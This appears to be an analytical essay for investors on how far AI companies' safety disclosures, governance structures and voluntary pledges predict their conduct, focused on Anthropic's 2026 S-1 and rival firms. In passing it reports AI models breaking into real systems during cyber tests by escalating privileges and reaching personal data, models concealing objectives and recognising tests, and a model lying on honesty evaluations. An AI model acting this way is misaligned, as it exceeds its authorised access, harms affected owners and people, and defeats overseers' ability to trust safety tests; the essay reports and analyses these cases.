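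The commission has not accused either company of breaking the law, so the investigation is not yet evidence that their safety statements were false, but it does show that such statements can have consequences. The FTC often settles such cases with orders that last many years, and violating an order can be far more expensive than the original deception. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

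### Three sentences from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company's public benefit purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An investor can check that the charter states this purpose, but no observation would settle whether Anthropic has lived up to it. A claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act would probably fail because a court would treat the statement as puffery. Shareholders who sue under Delaware's public benefit law must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. The directors win if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have made it.

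In the risk factors of its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An investor can look for the past failures and ask how serious they were. The words "have been" also matter legally. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when, they alleged, the company knew it already had. If Anthropic had written only that its safeguards "may" be circumvented, it would have invited the same claim.

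The most exact of the three statements, in Sharma's summary of the S-1, is that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers "before each model release". For each release, an investor can therefore check whether Anthropic published results and whether the tests came before the launch. If the team had skipped a model released before the S-1 took effect, the statement would have been false as a matter of fact, and neither the puffery defence nor *Omnicare* would protect Anthropic much. Section 11 will not help investors if the team first skips a model in 2027, but California could act if the compliance framework requires the analysis.

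But even this sentence covers only the testing. Anthropic wrote that it decides case by case how to respond to the results, and that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. It could therefore find an alarming capability and release the model anyway without making its statement false.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it left open

Risk factors take up 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer. Page counts are weak evidence because legal writing is repetitive, and the reports of past events are more useful.

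Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. An investor can compare that statement with the company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the reassurance would get a milder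 impression of the models' behaviour.

Anthropic also disclosed limits on its ability to tell whether its models are safe. Models may recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the draft that Reuters saw. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Models also write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. For an investor, these admissions weaken every later assurance that a model passed its tests. They are also believable, because a company selling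 shares has no commercial reason to invent them.

Anthropic was more guarded about what it would do. It acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and validate safety measures, but Mills mentions no commitment to stop if that happened. In the September draft, Anthropic gave no figure for spending on safety research and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the public version that Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did. On this point at least, Anthropic told investors, under legal liability, roughly what Amodei had told the public in his essay, which carried no such liability.

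### Whether the warnings cost anything

Sceptics can say that none of these warnings binds anybody. Anthropic can warn of catastrophe and release a more powerful model the next day without breaking its word. The warnings also protect the company, because a shareholder who loses money after a disaster will struggle to claim that it hid a danger it had described at length. Even a company that cared nothing for safety would want its lawyers to write a long list of risks, so the length of the list is very weak evidence that a company cares about safety.

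Mowshowitz also thought the S-1 rather tame. In his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The main passage does attribute the worry to "concerns" raised inside the organisation and elsewhere. Nolan noted that Amodei himself has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. State of AI had predicted in September that the company would describe its fears in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was about half right, since Anthropic did name "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but presented many of the dangers as things that could harm its business.

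Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objected to that framing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had described AI's risks to its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He would like a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover such harms. The statement would also be useful to a diversified fund.

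The best reply to the sceptics comes from a risk factor in Anthropic's S-1, where the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Such a warning protects the company from its shareholders, but because it is public, other people can use it against the company. If criminals used one of its models to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could quote the S-1 to argue that Anthropic had foreseen the harm, which is often an important step in proving negligence. Disclosure therefore constrains the company a little, because releasing a model with a known weakness becomes more expensive once the company has described the weakness in public.

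If Anthropic's S-1 gave a false account of an incident, shareholders could sue and regulators could act, so investors can give its factual disclosures considerable weight. Those disclosures are much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, because a careful company and a careless one would have to disclose much the same facts if they had the same incidents.

Liability also discourages promises. Plaintiffs can quote any firm commitment in an S-1, so lawyers will advise even a sincere company to write "may" where its chief executive would say "will". An investor should therefore not read too much into a missing pledge. If a company makes a firm promise in an essay or interview and then softens it in the S-1, that is more telling, and an investor can find such changes by comparing the two texts.

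## The case for asking who can stop a release

Anthropic told investors that it decides case by case whether to delay or withhold a model after testing it. Rohan Sharma, who helps to draft international AI standards, thinks investors should ask who makes that decision when holding back a model would be expensive. In his *Fortune* article of 28 October 2026, Sharma imagined a launch that the safety team wants to delay for more tests. The sales team has promised the model to customers, the company has reserved computing capacity, and the finance chief expects a gap in the quarter's revenue. Nobody objected to responsible AI as a mission statement, but a delay now requires an executive to accept a missed target. Sharma considers a safety commitment credible if someone can enforce the delay even when the chief executive objects.

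An investor can learn little from a large safety budget about who can stop a release, because management can fund a safety team and still overrule it. An accurate S-1 doesn't settle the question either, since a company can truthfully describe its review process even if the sales team wins every dispute.

### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma wants companies to specify, before a dispute begins, who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should be named and should record their reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead and explain later.

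A company also needs enough money to pause. If a three-month delay would cause a financial crisis, the safety team has little practical authority to order one. Before approving a launch, the board should therefore ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash, staff pay and the forecasts given to investors. Sharma offered ninety days as a stress test and did not claim that it was the right length for a pause. Bank supervisors similarly test whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession.

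Finally, managers who ignore the rules have to face consequences. Sharma proposed that any bypass of a safeguard be reported promptly to the responsible board committee, which would require a plan to correct the failure and penalise any unauthorised override.

### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees can also remove the directors they elect.

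Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five trustee seats are filled. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety.

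The trustees cannot halt a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace enough directors with people who would. That might work against a company that had been careless for a year, but it is probably too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

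A single share with 50.1% of the voting power gives the seven co-founders control of most other shareholder votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company that holds it. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic, so their voting power far exceeds their financial stake. Anthropic warned that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders, voting with employees, could overrule even the trust.

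An outside investor who thinks the trustees are neglecting their duties can sue to enforce the trust agreement only as part of a group with at least 10% of the relevant votes. The group must have held that much continuously for a year and keep it until the case ends. The trustees' shares and the founders' special share do not count towards the total. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, which presumably would not help a group reach 10%. Sharma noted that everyone else depends on the trustees, the company or the founders to enforce the agreement.

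The Responsible Scaling Policy is the more important document for decisions about particular models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. They inform the board and the trust afterwards.

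The board and the trust must both approve the report in one case, which is when Anthropic's decision to proceed rests heavily on marginal risk. That is the argument that its models add relatively little danger because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. This is the nearest thing the trustees have to a veto, but it has two weaknesses:

- The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so may end up judging whether the officer's own decision needs higher approval. The first two people in the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders.
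- The approval covers a periodic report. Anthropic can release several models between one report and the next, although it must publish a separate risk analysis for a significantly more capable one.

Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a set level of capability. The July 2026 version of the policy has no such rule.

The policy does require Anthropic to delay in some cases. One case is if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research (roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then hold back until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

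On 10 November, in a second amendment to its S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Whether Anthropic must delay may therefore soon depend on its own judgement of how far ahead it is. It can still pause for any other reason.

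Anthropic is weakest on consequences for breaches. Employees can report breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. But the policy commits the company only to "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and sets no penalty for an executive who releases a model without the required approval.

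### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI has, on paper, a more direct way to stop a release. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the main operating company. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can demand safeguards and halt a release. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee's chair may not be a director of the operating company, and directors who decide safety questions must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

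The foundation is less separate from the operating company than it sounds. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the foundation owned about a quarter of the company. If delaying a release reduced the value of those shares, the foundation would therefore have less money for its charitable work.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. Neither company has an outside trust or foundation that elects its directors. Both could easily afford to delay a new model, because most of their revenue comes from advertising and would continue during the delay. But no one independent of the founders could order either company to delay.

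Founder control is therefore poor evidence for or against safety. Founders who cared only about keeping their jobs would also want it, and it is common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

### What a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to try Sharma's stress test from outside. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, an increase of about 47%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Suppose that a 90-day delay wiped out one further quarter of growth at the same rate. The lost revenue would be

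$17 billion × 0.47 ≈ $8 billion.

At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so the loss would equal about 5% of that. Mowshowitz, working from the first version of the S-1, put the money on hand at $131 billion, which would make the loss 6%.

The bills that continue during the delay matter more than the revenue that never arrives, because missing revenue is not money spent. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, $6.9 billion more than in the second. If revenue and expenses both stayed flat during the delay, Anthropic would repeat its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. If expenses rose by another $6.9 billion while revenue stayed flat, the loss would be about $7.4 billion. If customers also moved half their spending elsewhere, the loss would be about $15.9 billion, and Anthropic's money would last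 nine such quarters.

These estimates are crude. Delaying a new model does not stop sales of existing ones, and some growth would come from customers using those more anyway, so the true loss might be well under $8 billion. It might also be far larger, because a company that falls a quarter behind stays behind. At 47% growth every quarter, the gap would be $8 billion in the first quarter, $11.7 billion in the second and $17.3 billion in the third, or $37 billion in all. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and it had already slowed from 144% the quarter before.

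The expenses are also an imperfect guide to cash. They include pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which uses cash, but they leave out much of what a company pays to build its own data centres. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If that were spread evenly over ten years, purely as an illustration, it would come to about $22 billion a quarter, more than the company's third-quarter revenue. It could not meet those bills for long without growing, so passing a 90-day test does not show that it could afford to pause for two years.

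Anthropic fairly clearly has the money to delay a single release, so if it released a model against the advice of its own testers, it could not plausibly blame a shortage of cash. It might still fear a fall in its share price, which would hurt employees paid in shares. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for OpenAI, whose accounts are still private.

### Whether staff can object safely

Whoever can stop a release usually depends on employees to report problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that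 it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

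Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke. Any AI company needs to protect secrets, and one that welcomed dissent might still dismiss someone for passing on material without permission. A company that wanted to silence critics would give the same reason for a dismissal. An investor should therefore treat the dismissals alone as only modest evidence that it is unsafe for staff to object at OpenAI.

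Whoever is right, remaining employees who cannot tell which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed will probably say less in all of them, and OpenAI had promised to admit more such evaluators. California's SB 53 offers limited help because its protection for staff does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rule it applied, or by letting its Safety and Security Committee review the case and report its findings.

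Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of its policy, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. These rules are sensible, but investors will learn how well they work only when an employee uses them to challenge a decision that senior managers badly want.

### Power on paper and power in use

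The main weakness of judging companies by their governance is that formal power to stop a release may have no effect. If a trust has never blocked a release, investors can't tell from that record whether managers are avoiding plans they expect it to reject or know that it will approve anything.

Even a board that uses its power can be forced to back down. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the employees and Microsoft could put enough pressure on them to undo the decision. Although the board had not been trying to stop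 a release, the episode is a warning against relying on an organisation chart to judge who could stop one.

Founder control makes such a reversal less likely if the founders want the delay. Armstrong predicted that investors would push out an executive who was too cautious. Public shareholders in Anthropic cannot do that while the founders' special share exists, so Amodei could miss several revenue targets for the sake of safety and keep his job. But the same share also protects him if he releases a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The share's effect on safety depends on what the founders want at the time, so an investor who relies on it is largely relying on their character.

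On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The announcement is evidence that Amodei will sometimes hold models back, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone could make him do so. He drew a similar distinction in the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". If he changed his mind next month, Anthropic's published rules would give the trustees no quick way to keep the pause in place.

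Better proof would be a case where management wanted to release a model, someone else stopped it, and the company held it back until it had met conditions set in advance. The delay should have cost identifiable revenue, and the person who ordered it should still have had the same job and powers a year later. One such case would be stronger evidence than many voluntary delays, because a company whose safeguards were only for show would be unlikely to let it happen.

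Companies seldom publish their internal disputes, so there may be such cases that investors haven't heard about. Anthropic already pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It could ask the reviewer to count how often the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust refused or delayed approval, and how often someone overrode them. Anthropic could then publish the totals without revealing anything about the models.

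## How well pledges have predicted conduct

If AI companies reliably kept their promises, investors would have much less reason to study their spending or boards. Researchers have tried to measure how often the companies keep their promises, mostly using evidence the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made essentially the same eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Seven signed first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September 2023, and Apple joined last. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images.

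Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

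OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. All sixteen companies had made much the same promises, so an investor could have predicted very little about a company's score from the fact that it had signed.

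Every company published its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only Google and Inflection, not OpenAI or Anthropic, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. The point required evidence that the company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. This indicator is more useful than the overall score for an investor who wants to know who can stop a release, although Google earned its point partly by building safety assessments into its launch process, which falls short of letting the team block a launch.

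The companies did worst on protecting model weights. At least ten of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting scores for Palantir is used (0% or 100%). They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34% and eight zeros. A company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret, so it could protect its weights and still score low. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the low scores on rewards, since outsiders will not respond to a reward they have never heard of.

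A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish any, except under one commitment on public reporting. Some scores are probably too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images automatically earned the points for marking them.

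The study also cannot show whether signing changed any company's behaviour, because it has no comparison group of companies that did not sign and no scores from before the pledges. Investors should therefore not read 83.3% as the chance that OpenAI will keep its next promise.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no indicators. For its summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to seven outside reviewers. The reviewers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The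 institute averaged their grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
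| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D- or an F overall. All nine did better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Most of the conduct it cited was political. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 and reversed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. Reviewers contrasted Demis Hassabis's public warnings with Google's policy record, which they called "largely uncooperative". At xAI, Musk had personally supported an earlier California safety bill while the company stayed silent on most policy questions.

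This evidence is relevant but supports a narrower conclusion than the institute drew. A company can lobby against a safety law and still run every test it promised, so the finding is weak evidence of how often companies skip those tests.

The institute also runs campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it says the Index is meant to work by "creating reputational pressure". One of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute also organised, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several prominent reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies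 that publish their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

A panel of worried experts will probably grade every company harshly, so the ranking deserves more trust than the grades, although Mistral disputes the ranking too. The grades also predict accidents poorly. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain the same summer its models broke into Hugging Face. That comparison is a little unfair, because companies with stronger models have more opportunities for such accidents.

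Neither scorecard provides a way to check what companies say about themselves. But the reviewers could compare successive versions of the companies' policies without inside access, and they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company in 2023 to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

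Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop most state-backed attackers from stealing model weights.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to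 the mast".

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many now expected the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Williams and Freund were more forgiving, pointing to a footnote that had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In 2023 this exception covered only extreme emergencies, but Anthropic broadened it in 2024, so the pledge had been conditional for well over a year before the company dropped it. Anthropic had nevertheless let people believe that it was binding. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

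Before the rewrite, the policy had affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards that the policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it built new filters to do so. But it first made the matching security standard somewhat easier to meet, by changing a footnote that same month so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its public history of the policy (2026).

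Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models able to do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with the much higher one for automating AI research.

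Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different explanation of why the old thresholds were a problem. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that they created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can make a company's reports on its own models less trustworthy, because an honest report might force it to stop. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the new, higher threshold, the consequences were much milder than they might have been under the old policy. Investors may therefore have to choose between stricter pledges and more candid reports.

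### OpenAI's revision, and disputes over wording

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* treated persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk that the company would test for. The April 2025 revision covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than that developer.

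OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", with stronger requirements for reducing them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular use. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he said in the same thread that he was happy overall to see an update, Fortune (2025) reported. Other experts praised the clearer risk categories. The revision improved the framework in some ways and weakened it in others. An investor who counted only the requirements would miss a new exception that rivals' behaviour can trigger, which could matter more than any of the requirements.

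Companies can also leave a promise as it is and interpret it narrowly. Gallagher collected several cases recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and is openly critical of them:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for hacking ability. Critics said that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it admitted it could not yet measure well.
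- Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. That same month it released a version of Gemini that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the model it had evaluated. Google said that the existing evaluations applied and that it had run further ones, which it did not publish at the time.
- In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time and said that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code.

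The xAI case is the clearest because the company had set a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. In the other two cases, whether the company broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and nobody outside the companies had the authority to decide that before the launch.

### Whether a revised promise is a broken one

Anthropic and OpenAI never promised to keep their policies unchanged. Anthropic called its policy a living document, published each version and gave reasons for the rewrite. Investors who treat every revision as a breach would punish companies for correcting mistakes and give them a reason to promise as little as possible. But a promise that a company can cancel at will is closer to a statement of current plans than a commitment. Publishing the changes does not compensate people who took a job, bought shares or opposed a new law because of the promise.

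When a company revises a pledge, the timing matters. If it makes the change long before the pledge's condition could be met, and takes on another commitment of similar weight, it has probably changed its mind. If it removes a limit just as a model approaches it, the change has the same effect on conduct as breaking the promise, even if the company's reasons are good. Anthropic's rewrite falls between these cases. It came before any model had triggered a pause, but only two weeks after the company had said it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. The rewrite also added regular Risk Reports, which no other developer published in the same structured way.

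For an investor who wants to forecast conduct, whether to call the revision a breach matters less than how likely the pledge is to hold when it becomes expensive. That chance has three parts:

chance that the pledge constrains the company = chance that the wording survives × chance that the company agrees the condition has been met × chance that it then complies

Suppose an investor estimates a 70% chance that a company will not weaken a pledge, a 70% chance that it will then accept that the pledge applies, and a 90% chance that it will then obey. The chance that all three happen is about 44%. These figures are invented, but the record suggests that the first should be low for pause pledges, since all four of the leading American developers that the Index examined had weakened theirs. It should be higher for pledges that would not threaten a launch. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of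 the goals on its new list of safety projects, including one to write an internal report on how long it should keep users' data.

The lack of a pledge can mislead investors too. Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Oil companies, banks and the Business Roundtable

Researchers studying other industries have had better data for comparing promises with spending. In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka (2022) studied the four companies from 2009 to 2020. They counted climate-related terms in annual reports, separated pledges from concrete actions in business strategies, and examined investment and production. The companies discussed climate and transition much more over the period, especially BP and Shell. Their strategies contained more pledges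 than actions, and their spending on clean energy was "insignificant and opaque".

BP answered that the study was backward-looking and missed most of what the company had done since it set a net-zero goal in 2020. This was reasonable, because new strategies take years to appear in the accounts. But in February 2025 BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year and raised its spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion. An investor who had relied on the spending record would have predicted this better than one who believed the 2020 plan.

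*Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, uses loan records from 19 European countries to compare banks that pledged to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero with banks that did not, before and after the pledges. Both groups lent less to the polluting sectors that the pledging banks had targeted. The researchers could rule out that the pledge caused banks to cut lending to firms in those sectors by more than 2.6%. Pledging did improve the banks' ratings for environmental and social responsibility.

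Banks often reply that they do more good by persuading a polluting customer to change than by dropping it. The researchers also tested this and found that firms were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank set one. More specific promises may work better. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that banks with strong policies against financing coal reduced their lending to coal companies.

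In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement with 181 signatories saying that companies should serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, a paper by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, compared the signatories with other firms in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties, and they spent more on lobbying.

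Much of this conduct came before the statement, which was about what the companies would do in future, and large firms attract more inspections. Both points weaken the study as a test of broken promises, but they matter less to an investor who wants to know what kind of company signs. If firms with worse records are more likely to sign, a pledge has a likelihood ratio below 1 and should slightly lower an investor's confidence in the company. Similarly, Sastry and her colleagues found that the banks with the most lending to polluting industries were especially likely to make the commitment.

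AI companies may not follow that pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories of the White House commitments scored 69% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. But the scoring favors companies that publish more, and the first seven included several of the largest companies, which publish a great deal.

The designs of the oil and banking studies would be hard to apply to AI companies. An oil company's spending on wind farms is separate, at least in principle, from its spending on wells, and a regulator can see which firms a bank lends to. Emissions give both industries a common measure of results. AI safety has no agreed measure of results, and no agreed way to separate safety spending from other spending. A team that makes a model more reliable may be doing safety research and product development at once, and companies don't share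 a definition of safety spending that would let investors compare their budgets.

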